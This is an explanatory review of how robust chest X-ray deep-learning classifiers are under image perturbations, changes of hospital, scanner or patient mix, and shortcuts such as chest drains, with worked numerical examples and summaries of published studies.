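A stress test starts with labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. The researcher chooses a type of change, makes altered copies of every image at several strengths, and runs the same network on the originals and the copies. The patients are the same in both sets, so any difference in the results comes from the alteration.

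Researchers can then measure how much AUROC falls, how much the average confidence changes, and how many decisions flip:

flip rate = images whose decision changes / all images

An image change can affect one of these measures and leave another unchanged. If it doubles every logit, confidence rises, but AUROC stays the same and no decision flips at a threshold of 0.5. Adding 3 to every logit, as in the earlier example of a new machine, also leaves AUROC unchanged but can flip many decisions. For a rare finding whose scores all lie far below the threshold, noise could scramble the ranking without flipping any decisions.

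Accuracy can also stay steady while individual predictions flip. Suppose five of ten patients with X-rays have an effusion, and the system reports an effusion when the logit is above 0. Someone then rotates all ten images slightly.

| Patient | Effusion? | Logit before | Logit after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | 3 | Stays right |
| B | Yes | 2 | −1 | Right to wrong |
| C | Yes | 1 | 1 | Stays right |
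| D | Yes | 1 | 1 | Stays right |
| E | Yes | −1 | 2 | Wrong to right |
| F | No | −3 | −3 | Stays right |
| G | No | −2 | 1 | Right to wrong |
| H | No | −1 | −1 | Stays right |
| I | No | −1 | −1 | Stays right |
| J | No | 1 | −2 | Wrong to right |

Accuracy (80%), AUROC (0.88) and average confidence are the same before and after the rotation, because it only swapped scores between patients with the same true answer. Yet four of the ten decisions flipped, and the classifier now misses patient B's effusion.

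The flip rate also has a weakness, because it counts E and J, whose answers improved. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) therefore adds a conditional degradation rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong or "unsure". In the example, this rate is two out of eight, or 25%.

A flip rate also depends on how many images started near the threshold, because a decision can flip only if the logit moves at least as far as its original distance from the threshold. Two networks whose logits move equally far can therefore have very different flip rates. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a similar rule for classifiers that choose among several classes, without assuming anything about the network.

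### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *Vision Transformers are More Robust to Real-World Medical Image Variations*, Chan trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14. A convolutional network such as DenseNet builds patterns from neighbouring pixels, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. On unaltered images, both models had a weighted average AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79 across 14 findings.

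Chan then inverted, flipped, rotated and resized the 25,596 test images and changed their brightness and contrast. The transformer had a significantly higher AUROC under most of these changes, and its list of reported findings changed less under all of them. Chan measured the changes in the list with the Jaccard loss:

Jaccard loss = 1 − (findings reported both times / findings reported at least once)

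A report that changes from "effusion and cardiomegaly" to "effusion" has a loss of 0.5. With so many test images, even a small advantage can be statistically significant. Chan also compared only one network of each kind, so the advantage may not hold for transformers in general.

### Noise: a collapse and almost no effect

Jiu and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on ChestX-ray14 to tell one disease from another, then averaged their results. With 10 photons per pixel, the AUROC for pneumothorax against atelectasis fell from 0.737 to 0.382. The strongest electronic noise, with a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white, lowered the AUROC for effusion against oedema from 0.740 to about 0.28. Both reduced values are well below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, so with noise the networks tended to rank the two diseases in the wrong order. Jiu and colleagues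 don't have an explanation for why each pair was so sensitive to one kind of noise.

Erenstein and colleagues found that the noise expected from lower X-ray doses had almost no effect on classifier performance. They X-rayed a phantom at several exposures to measure how noise grows as the dose falls, then added similar noise to MIMIC-CXR images to imitate dose cuts of 50% and 75%. They trained a separate network for each of seven findings at two image sizes. The average change in AUROC was 0.005 at 254 by 305 pixels and 0.002 at 127 by 152. The largest drop was for pneumonia, from 0.777 to 0.760.

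The two studies used very different amounts of noise. A 75% cut leaves a quarter of the photons, while Jiu and colleagues' most severe setting leaves a hundredth of what they call a realistic low dose. They describe that setting as a stress test, not a model of routine care.

The effect of noise also depends on whether it is added before or after the image is shrunk. Erenstein and colleagues added noise to the full-size image and then shrank it, which averages neighbouring pixels and cancels much of the noise. If each new pixel averages 136 old ones, as when a typical VinDr-CXR image shrinks to 224 by 224, independent noise falls by a factor of √136, or about 12. In four of Erenstein and colleagues' images, shrinking to the larger of the two sizes reduced the noise from the 75% cut by a factor of about seven. Jiu and colleagues added noise to ChestX-ray14 images, which the dataset's creators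 had already shrunk and converted to 8 bits.

A moderate dose cut probably does little harm to a classifier that looks for large findings in small images. Products that use images of 1,025 by 1,025 pixels average away less noise, and Erenstein and colleagues call for tests at higher resolutions.

### Compression, blur and small findings

Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, tested a commercial nodule detector on chest X-rays from 335 patients who had surgery for a lung nodule. The detector found the nodule in 188 of the uncompressed images, 184 at 10:1 compression and 175 at 50:1. Only the drop at 50:1 was statistically significant. The share of false positives also fell at 50:1, from 13% to 10%, so the detector was marking fewer spots overall.

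At least 13 patients lost a correct detection after compression. Because 13 is the net loss, the number is higher if the software also detected some nodules after compression that it had missed before. These patients' nodules were suspicious enough to remove, so the result may not apply to screening, where nodules are often smaller and fainter.

The most detailed comparison of ordinary image changes used images of wrists, not chests. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. They applied more than 40 alterations to 640 test images, 295 of which showed a fracture.

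| Change | Accuracy | Fractures found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Noise, standard deviation of 6 shades | 77.3% | 88.1% | 70.3% |
| Strongest blur | 72.0% | 84.1% | 65.3% |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Whole image shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 91.5% | 63.5% |
| Strongest local contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 53.9% | 93.5% |
| Screenshot from one image viewer | 78.1% | 88.1% | 71.2% |

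Noise and contrast enhancement led to nearly the same accuracy through opposite errors. With noise, the network missed 35 fractures and raised 110 false alarms. With contrast enhancement, which people use to make X-rays easier to read, it missed 136 fractures and raised 11 false alarms. A hospital that monitored only accuracy couldn't tell these two failures apart.

A scaphoid fracture can be a thin line, and noise of 6 shades of gray is enough to look like one or hide one. The closest equivalents in the chest are probably small nodules and the edge of a small pneumothorax, so results for effusion or cardiomegaly may overstate how robust a classifier is on these findings.

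### Foundation models

Foundation models learn general image features from a large collection, and developers then adapt them to tasks with fewer labels. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four foundation models on ChestX-ray14. One, I-JEPA, had learned from photographs, and the other three had learned from medical images. The researchers kept each model fixed, trained a small classifier on its features and measured the average AUROC for 14 findings on 1,000 test images.

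| Model | Unaltered | Noise, standard deviation 0.5 | Brightness × 2.2 | Contrast × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

No model was best under every change. Heavy noise hurt only I-JEPA, the model trained on photographs, while brightness and contrast changes did more damage to the medical models. But I-JEPA's classifier started with an AUROC of only 0.58, so it could not fall much further before reaching chance level (0.5). A simpler classifier on the same features reached 0.75 on unaltered images, so the one in the stress test was using them poorly. Mansur and colleagues also tested a substitute for X-WIN, which they trained on a smaller dataset because the original model wasn't public.

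They also measured how similar each image's features were before and after the change. For CheXWorld and X-WIN, similarity was often lowest at the brightness and contrast settings labelled mildest, although AUROC kept falling at later settings. The numbering may explain this, because "Level 1" is a brightness factor of 0.3 or a contrast factor of 0.2, both drastic changes. Darkening can change the features a lot while keeping the information that separates sick from healthy patients, so a large shift doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions.

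Models that link images with text have similar problems. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) tested models that match chest X-rays to their reports, and all of them got substantially worse even with mild noise. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) covers eight kinds of medical image and 40 perturbations. It reports that models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, degraded nearly twice as much as models that had all their weights retrained.

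### Reports of almost no loss

*HybridCATNet* (Ather, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise, brightness changes of up to 15% and rotations of up to 10° lowered its pneumonia classifier's accuracy and sensitivity by less than 1.2% on average. That is a much better result than most of those above, but the test was also much easier.

The changes were mild, and the network had already trained on noise, brightness changes and rotations of up to 15°. The standard preparation of each image included histogram equalisation, which can undo much of a uniform brightness change. A quality filter had removed about 3.2% of the images imported from a second dataset, including blurred and badly exposed ones.

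The choice of images probably helped as well. All the pneumonia images came from a collection of children's X-rays, while about 2,600 of the 4,205 normal images came from the second dataset. A network could distinguish many of the normal images from the pneumonia images by recognising their source, and mild noise or a small rotation wouldn't hide the source.

Because of these differences, ranking the studies by their headline drops in performance is misleading. Noise of 6 shades lowered the accuracy of Lin and colleagues' wrist classifier by 15 percentage points, while noise of about 128 shades barely changed the AUROC of three of Mansur and colleagues' models. The size of the finding, the image size when the noise is added, the training images and the starting accuracy can matter more than the strength of the noise. A fair comparison would run the same altered images through every network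 and report flips for each finding.

### Probabilistic robustness

Worst-case robustness asks whether any allowed perturbation makes the answer wrong. Probabilistic robustness asks how often a random one does. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it for an image x with correct label y as

R(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn at random and no larger than γ

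Here f is the classifier's answer and γ is the budget, the largest perturbation allowed. If the original answer was correct, 1 − R is the chance that a random perturbation changes it. If the original answer was wrong, 1 − R differs from that chance, because a perturbation can change the answer to the correct one.

A researcher tests the classifier on random perturbations and measures the share of correct answers. If 300 perturbations produce no error, the true error rate is probably below 1%. That estimate applies only to the kind of perturbation tested, so an error rate measured with noise can't be used to predict the effect of blur.

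For the linear effusion classifier, the image with a logit of 2 fails the worst-case test when each pixel can change by at most one shade, but its probabilistic robustness to random changes of that size is practically 1. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the classifier's answer for this image would flip about four times in a million, compared with about 13% of the time for an image with a logit of 0.5.

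Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness on PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. A ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its average probabilistic robustness was 66.0% for defocus blur and 40.2% for motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on unaltered images and more robust to defocus blur (72.3%), but about equally robust to motion blur (40.7%) and changes in colour saturation (76.9%, against 77.0% for ResNet-18). The method can also be used on chest X-rays, but these percentages don't apply to them because X-rays have no colour and show much larger structures.

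Probabilistic robustness is the more useful measure of everyday reliability, provided that the random changes resemble those that occur in the hospital. Worst-case robustness matters when someone might choose the perturbation deliberately.

### Training on altered images, and denoising

The usual remedy is to include altered images in training. Anand, Krithivasan and Roy (2024), in *RoMIA*, tried this on smartphone photos of X-rays, a common problem in telemedicine. They trained six convolutional networks on CheXpert to detect five findings. AUROC was 10% to 14% lower on smartphone photos than on the original files.

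Their method has three steps:

- **Noise-added training:** They replaced 25% of the training images with altered copies that imitate glare, tilt and moiré, the stripes that appear in photos of screens.
- **Input mixing:** They blended 500 images from the NIH collection with CheXpert images and trained the network briefly on the results.
- **Denoising:** Before classifying an image, they split it into coarse and fine wave patterns and removed some of the finest. They removed as much as they could without lowering AUROC on clean images by more than 0.005.

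Together these steps raised AUROC on the photos by 3% to 5% and reduced misclassifications by 22.6% on average, so more than half of the original loss remained. Training with simulated glare, tilt and moiré helped more than training with blur or changes in brightness and contrast. Anand and colleagues suggest this is because the test images were photographs. The benefit extended to real photos, but it depended on the simulated effects closely matching the real ones.

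Denoising can also remove the fine detail needed to detect small findings such as nodules. Their test couldn't show this because most of its five findings (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and effusion) are large. Strong compression also removes fine detail, and it caused Kohzai and colleagues' detector to miss nodules.

Mansur and colleagues retrained their small classifiers on clean and altered images together. Under the strongest changes, I-JEPA's average AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.68, CheXWorld's from 0.54 to 0.62, and the other two models' by only about 0.02. But I-JEPA had scored only 0.65 on unaltered images before the retraining, so part of its gain probably came from the extra training itself. The test also used the same kinds of change as the training, at the same maximum strength, so it can't show whether the retraining would help with new kinds of change.

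The researchers also tried to make the models robust without training on altered images. They used a codebook that replaced each local feature with the closest of 128 stored patterns, hoping that a slightly altered feature would still match the same pattern. AUROC still fell on altered images for all four models, and I-JEPA's dropped from 0.70 to an average of 0.55. However, the design added the original features back after the replacement, so the alterations could bypass the codebook.

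A developer who trains and tests a classifier with a fixed list of image alterations can still misjudge how it will perform on a new scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares ordinary perturbation tests, which apply such alterations, with real results on chest X-rays from other scanners. Performance fell substantially on Philips scanners, and the perturbation tests consistently underestimated the drop. They also failed to predict an improvement on another type of scanner. Counterfactual images, which imitate how the same X-ray would look on the other scanner, correctly predicted the direction of both changes.

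## Moving to another hospital: equipment, patients and labels

Moving a classifier to another hospital changes the equipment, the patients and the labels at once, so a drop in accuracy can have several causes, each needing a different fix. Different labels can lower the measured accuracy even when the classifier's answers are as good as before.

### Four shifts in one move

Let d stand for whether a patient really has a finding, c for the kind of patient (age, other illnesses, severity), x for the image and y for the label in the dataset. How often each combination occurs at a hospital is the product of four terms, in which the bar means "given":

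P(d, c, x, y) = P(d) · P(c | d) · P(x | c, d) · P(y | d, c, x)

A distribution shift is a change in any of these terms between training and use. The table lists them in the same order.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Disease prevalence | A trauma unit sees more pneumothoraces than a screening clinic |
| Patient mix | Patients without an effusion are healthy at one hospital and have heart failure at another |
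| Image appearance | A new machine shows the same effusion in a paler grey |
| Label meaning | One hospital's reports call a borderline heart enlarged, and another's call it normal |

A drop in prevalence alone leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUROC unchanged, but it can greatly reduce precision. In Rafferty and Rajan's subsets, 10% of CheXpert images had a pneumothorax label, compared with 0.2% of PadChest images. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would have a precision of 48% at the first rate and 2% at the second. If it was trained at the first rate, its probabilities would also be too high at the second, though a simple formula can correct them if both rates are known.

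Patient mix matters because a classifier rarely works equally well for everyone. Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet161, trained and tested on CheXpert, had an AUROC of 0.88 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.60 for those under 40. It could therefore perform worse at a hospital with younger patients, even one with the same X-ray machines as Stanford, where the CheXpert images were taken.

Label quality also differs between datasets. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, asked a radiologist whether one named finding was present in each of 480 radiographs. The radiologist agreed with 63% of the labels from ChestX-ray14 and 86% of those from VinDr-CXR. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between readers, since two radiologists who read the same 150 images agreed on only 74%. Still, a classifier that gave the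 same answers as this radiologist would appear much less accurate on ChestX-ray14 than on VinDr-CXR.

### From the X-ray tube to the network

A detector turns the radiation that reaches each pixel into a number. The vendor's software then applies a tone curve, which sets how bright each reading looks, and a display window, which determines which readings appear black and which appear white. CT scanners calibrate their output to a common scale on which water is 0. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* that X-ray images have no such standard, so the detector's response, the curve, the window and the number of bits per pixel can vary between vendors. Radiologists also adjust the window by hand.

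Some of these differences are easy to undo. A higher exposure multiplies all the readings by roughly the same factor, and rescaling every image to the same average and spread cancels that out. A different tone curve is harder to undo. Suppose a vendor replaces each grey value x with its square root. Values of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 become 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87, so two equal steps of 0.25 turn into steps of 0.21 and 0.16. Rescaling can't make those steps equal again because it multiplies both by the same factor.

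This affects the network from its first layer. An edge-detecting filter subtracts neighbouring pixels, so in this example its response to an edge shrinks by about 17% in the darker area and 36% in the brighter one. The later layers still use the weights they learned from the old responses.

The patient's position changes the image before any software does. X-rays spread out from the tube, so they magnify whatever lies far from the detector:

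magnification = distance from tube to detector / distance from tube to heart

For a standard standing image, the X-rays enter from the back (a posteroanterior, or PA, view) and the detector touches the front of the chest. If the detector is 180 cm from the tube and 10 cm from the heart, the magnification is 180/170, or 1.06. At the bedside, the X-rays enter from the front (an anteroposterior, or AP, view), the detector lies behind the patient's back and the tube is usually closer. With distances of 100 cm and 18 cm, the magnification is 100/82, or 1.22. The same heart looks 15% wider than in the PA view, while the ribcage's apparent width increases by less. AP images also come mostly from sicker patients, so a hospital that takes more AP images has a different patient mix as well as different-looking images.

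### Matching one vendor's images to another's

To find out how much the tone curve matters, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect pneumonia on images from one scanner. They kept it fixed and tested it on images from a second scanner, with and without a correction. A small additional network chose the strength of the correction, α, for each image, and applied this step several times:

x_new = x + α · x · (1 − x)

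Black (0) and white (1) stay the same, while a positive α brightens the greys between them. With α = 0.5, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.625. Within an image, all pixels with the same grey value get the same new value, so the correction can't add a local pattern. The small network was trained to reduce the classifier's errors, so if it could have changed pixels individually, it might have learned to make adversarial perturbations that produced the right answers.

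| Test images | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Same scanner as in training | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Second scanner, uncorrected | 55.3% | 97.0% |
| Second scanner, corrected | 71.0% | 73.3% |

Half of the test patients had pneumonia, so the precision and sensitivity imply that false alarms fell from about 78 to about 30 in every 100 patients without pneumonia after the correction. Missed cases rose from 3 to 27 in every 100 patients with pneumonia.

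The correction brought the classifier close to its performance on the original scanner, but a higher decision threshold might have done the same. Lu and colleagues didn't report an AUROC for pneumonia, which would have shown whether the ranking improved. They trained the correction on labelled images from the second scanner, and a hospital could instead use those images to choose a new threshold.

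Their results for mammograms are better evidence that a correction can improve the ranking. On one vendor's images, the AUROC for breast density was 0.52 with the full range of greys, 0.80 with the vendor's display window and 0.89 with the learned curve. On another vendor's images it was 0.90 with or without the curve.

### Traces of the scanner in a network's features

Networks trained on large and varied collections still encode information about the equipment. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran 18 public foundation models on radiographs from 79 sites in the United States and trained a simple linear classifier on each model's embedding, the list of numbers it computes for an image. On average, these classifiers identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with an accuracy of 0.857, compared with 0.319 for always choosing the most common manufacturer. They identified the institution,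 out of 37, with an accuracy of 0.466, compared with 0.203 for always choosing the most common institution.

They also measured how much the models agreed on which radiographs resembled each other. The source dataset alone explained 48% of the variation in agreement across images, the view explained 36%, and the 14 findings explained only 10%.

Rafferty and Rajan trained a DenseNet161 to identify which of four datasets an image came from, and it achieved a near-perfect F1 score of 0.993. Text printed on the images may have helped. Both studies show that images contain information about where they came from, but neither shows that a disease classifier uses it.

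### Four datasets and seven networks

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) showed early on that good results at the hospitals that supply the training images don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

Rafferty and Rajan used four datasets, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and trained seven convolutional networks on each: ResNet50, ResNet101, ResNeXt101, DenseNet161, EfficientNetV2-S and two sizes of ConvNeXt. They tested each of the 28 classifiers on held-out images from its own dataset and from the other three, making 84 external tests. They used only PA images, so differences between standing and bedside views can't explain the results.

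The classifiers had six labels: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and lung cancer. "Lung cancer" meant a lung lesion in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but a mass or nodule in the other two datasets. For each label, Rafferty and Rajan chose the threshold with the best F1 score on validation images from the training dataset, then used it for every test.

This table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven networks and six labels.

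| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Average AUROC fell from 0.88 in internal tests to 0.63 in external tests, F1 from 0.74 to about 0.31, and specificity from 0.71 to about 0.17. Sensitivity was usually very high because the classifiers marked nearly every finding as present. A program that gave all six labels, including "no finding", to every image in the MIMIC-CXR subset would have an average F1 of about 0.26 without analyzing any of them, only slightly below the classifiers' 0.31.

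The ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 came closest to calling every image positive. On MIMIC-CXR it had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001, according to the paper's results table (the text swaps the two numbers). Its AUROC there was 0.66, so its scores still partly separated positive from negative images, but applying the old thresholds lost that information.

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that a change of hospital damages thresholds more than ranking. That fits the transfers between ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, but it doesn't fit many of the others. In 31 of the 84 external tests, AUROC, which measures ranking, was below 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

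Losses this large may not be typical. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once per dataset, and similar networks sometimes gave very different results. After training on MIMIC-CXR, ResNet101 had an AUROC of 0.86 on PadChest and ResNeXt101 had 0.49. Rafferty and Rajan think the pair of datasets matters more than the network, but a gap this wide suggests that chance in training also affected the results.

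Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, describing each image by its similarity to 1,024 reference radiographs, and found much smaller drops in performance. AUROC fell by 0.077 on CheXpert and 0.040 on ChestX-ray14, and did not change significantly on PadChest or VinDr-CXR. The largest drop, 0.151, was on a dataset of children's X-rays.

### Thresholds can fail in either direction

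Too many scores landed above the thresholds in Rafferty and Rajan's tests, but too few did for a commercial system from Thailand. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026) developed the system on 874,858 PA images from one Bangkok hospital and tested it on 5,992 images from 13 other Thai hospitals. Radiologists had checked the labels in both test sets, so a difference in label quality is a less likely explanation.

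| | Bangkok hospital | 13 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC, nine findings | 0.994 | 0.970 |
| Average sensitivity | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| Average specificity | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| AUROC for atelectasis | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Sensitivity for atelectasis | 91.1% | 66.9% |

The system still ranked patients with atelectasis above nearly all the others, but a third of those with atelectasis now scored below the threshold. For pulmonary oedema, sensitivity fell from 95.8% to 77.4%. A new hospital therefore can't raise or lower all the vendor's thresholds as a precaution. It has to find out which way its own scores have moved. Counting alerts isn't enough, since alerts could fall because the classifier is missing disease or because fewer patients have it.

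### Grouping images by their frequency spectrum

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) looked for unreliable groups of images without using scanner names, patient records or the classifier's features. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Long waves carry broad shading, such as the pale area of an effusion, while short waves carry edges, fine lung markings and noise.

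If S(u, v) is the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, the radially averaged power spectrum is

P(r) = average of S(u, v) over all waves with √(u² + v²) = r

This reduces the image to a single curve that shows how much of it is coarse structure and how much is fine detail, regardless of direction. Halimi and colleagues first resized all the images in the same way, because shrinking an image removes fine detail.

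They then compared the shapes of two curves with the correlation distance:

distance = 1 − correlation(P₁, P₂)

For example, a curve with the values 8, 4 and 2 is at distance zero from one with the values 16, 8 and 4, because doubling the strength of every wave leaves the shape the same. The first curve's distance to one with the values 8, 4 and 4, which has more fine detail or noise, is about 0.05.

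Halimi and colleagues first sorted the test images into 2 to 10 groups with similar spectral curves. For comparison, they made random groups of the same sizes with the same share of positive images. AUROC consistently varied more between the spectral groups than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much, so the shape of the spectrum is related to how well the classifier works.

A second method started with every image as its own group and kept merging the two closest groups until the remaining ones were too far apart. The researchers pooled all groups with fewer than 10 images into one set of outliers. They had used CheXpert to train a separate DenseNet-121 for each of three findings. The table shows AUROC on all test images from three other datasets, then on the outliers alone.

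| Finding | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.739 → 0.530 | 0.778 → 0.737 | 0.888 → 0.931 |
| Consolidation | 0.765 → 0.575 | 0.793 → 0.772 | 0.848 → 0.776 |
| Effusion | 0.787 → 0.660 | 0.835 → 0.645 | 0.920 → 0.956 |

The outliers did worse in seven of the nine comparisons and better in two, both on PadChest. On CheXpert itself, they did about as well as the other groups. An unusual spectrum is therefore a reason to check a classifier's accuracy on such images, but it doesn't mean the output is wrong.

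For effusion on ChestX-ray14, the worst spectral group had an AUROC of 0.645, while groups based on age, sex or view all ranged from 0.82 to 0.87. PA images scored 0.845 and AP images 0.827, a small difference given how much the view changes the picture. The comparison makes the spectral method look somewhat better than it is, because it uses the worst of several groups, chosen after measuring them all, and small groups can have a low AUROC by chance. The method also doesn't identify why a group has its spectrum, which could be due to the scanner, the processing or the patients' build.

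### Comparing patients with similar histories

The effect of patient mix is hard to isolate across hospitals because equipment and labelling can change too. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) therefore used only MIMIC-CXR, a single-hospital dataset. They selected patients with discharge summaries from earlier stays and trained text classifiers on those summaries to estimate how likely each label was before the new X-ray. Using the text alone, the classifiers predicted effusion with an AUROC of 0.745 and pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.712.

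They then tested a DenseNet-121 that used only the images. For oedema, its AUROC was 0.90 among the quarter of patients with the lowest estimated risk and 0.81 among the quarter with the highest. For atelectasis, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.74.

In the next test, the researchers paired each patient who had a finding with one who didn't but had almost the same estimated risk. This removed most of the low-risk patients without the finding, who had been easy to tell apart from those who had it. AUROC fell significantly for all 13 labels, for example from 0.92 to 0.85 for effusion and from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax.

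A gentler version kept all the patients but weighted them so that their history no longer predicted the label:

weight = P(y) / P(y | c)

Here c is the estimated risk. If 20% of all patients have an effusion, an effusion counts four times in a patient with an estimated risk of 5% and 0.4 times in a patient with an estimated risk of 50%. AUROC again fell for every label, but the drop was significant for only six.

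Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations. The network may be using signs of a patient's general condition to guess the label. Or the X-rays of high-risk patients without the finding may be harder to tell from those of patients who have it, perhaps because the high-risk patients have other diseases. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Under either explanation, a hospital that mostly X-rays patients with a suspected disease should expect a lower AUROC than one that screens healthy people. The same threshold will also produce different error rates at the two hospitals. In this study, high-risk patients had higher scores overall, so a single threshold gave higher sensitivity and lower specificity for them than for low-risk patients.

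### What re-tuning, normalisation and local data repair

The easiest fix is to choose new thresholds using labelled images from the new hospital. This can help when all the scores have shifted but images with the finding still mostly score higher than those without it. The Thai system's AUROC for atelectasis was still 0.983 at the other hospitals, so a lower threshold would probably have caught most of the missed cases without many more false alarms, though Chamveha and colleagues didn't test this. No threshold can correct a ranking as poor as that of the ChestX-ray14 networks on CheXpert, where their average AUROC was 0.51.

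Re-tuning also needs enough positive cases. Chamveha and colleagues had 118 images with atelectasis from the other hospitals, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 75%, around their measured value of 66.9%. Re-tuning is much harder for rare findings, such as pneumothorax, which had only 48 cases among the 20,817 images in Rafferty and Rajan's PadChest subset. If the local labels follow a different definition of the disease, re-tuning will fit the thresholds to that definition, whether or not it is better.

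Normalisation adjusts the images instead. Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan (2025), in *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model*, cropped each image to the area around the lungs and then gave it a fixed average brightness and spread:

x_new = (x − image average) / image spread × target spread + target average

On a collection of children's X-rays, cropping alone raised the F1 score for pneumonia from 0.85 to 0.86, rescaling alone raised it to 0.88, and both together raised it to 0.89. Using both also generally helped on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, but it brought no consistent gain on MIMIC-CXR, where the hospital took the images in more varied ways.

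Each network was validated on the same dataset it was trained on, so despite the paper's title, these results don't show that normalisation helps a classifier move between hospitals. The formula is also linear, so it can correct for exposure but not for a different tone curve. Lu and colleagues tested transfer between vendors and found that a similar rescaling lowered the AUROC on one vendor's mammograms from 0.90 to 0.88.

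Training on local data can repair the ranking itself. On CheXpert images, the networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on CheXpert had an average AUROC of 0.81, while those trained on data from elsewhere had between 0.51 and 0.59. Part of that advantage may come from learning the hospital's labelling habits and the traces its equipment leaves in the images, rather than from better diagnosis. The local training set contained about 11,000 images, far fewer than the full public datasets, but a hospital would still need a label for each one.

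Training a classifier on images from the same country may not be enough to make it reliable at a new hospital. The Thai system was trained on X-rays from hundreds of thousands of Thai patients, but it still missed a third of the atelectasis cases at other Thai hospitals. Chamveha and colleagues didn't compare it with a system trained abroad, so their study can't show how much the Thai training data helped.

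## Shortcuts: drains, markers and other features that stand in for disease

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can fail even at the hospital that supplied its training images when a patient has the shortcut feature without the disease or the disease without the feature. The best-studied shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert between the ribs to let out the air trapped in a pneumothorax.

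### Why training favours the drain

A small pneumothorax may show only as a thin line near the edge of the lung, whereas a drain is a long, bright tube. Doctors usually insert a drain for pneumothorax after diagnosing it, so most images that show such a drain also carry a pneumothorax label. The training penalty depends only on the label and the predicted probability, so it is just as low when the network gets the right answer from the tube as from the lung.

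Suppose a hospital has 1,000 radiographs, 100 of them with a pneumothorax, and a classifier that detects drains and ignores the lungs.

| Patients | Number | Classifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | Present | Right |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | Absent | Wrong |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 45 | Present | Wrong |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 855 | Absent | Right |

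Sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 95%. A random positive image outscores a random negative one in 76% of pairs and ties with it in 23%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.875. Despite this respectable score, the classifier misses all 20 untreated patients. They are the ones who need to be detected, because a doctor has already found and treated the other 80.

A classifier that detects only drains can still give probabilities that are accurate on average. Of the 125 patients with a drain, 64% have a pneumothorax, compared with 2.3% of the 875 without a drain. The classifier's penalty is smallest when it outputs exactly those two probabilities. Their logits are 0.58 and −3.75, so the drain alone raises the logit by 4.3.

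A real network also uses the appearance of the lungs. Suppose the visible signs of a collapsed lung add 2 to the logit. With a drain in the image, the total is 2.58 and the probability is 0.93. Without the drain, the same lung gets a logit of −1.75 and a probability of 0.15. At a threshold of 0.5, the system wrongly classifies the untreated patient as having no pneumothorax, with a confidence of 0.85, and a rule that refers uncertain cases to a radiologist would probably not refer this one.

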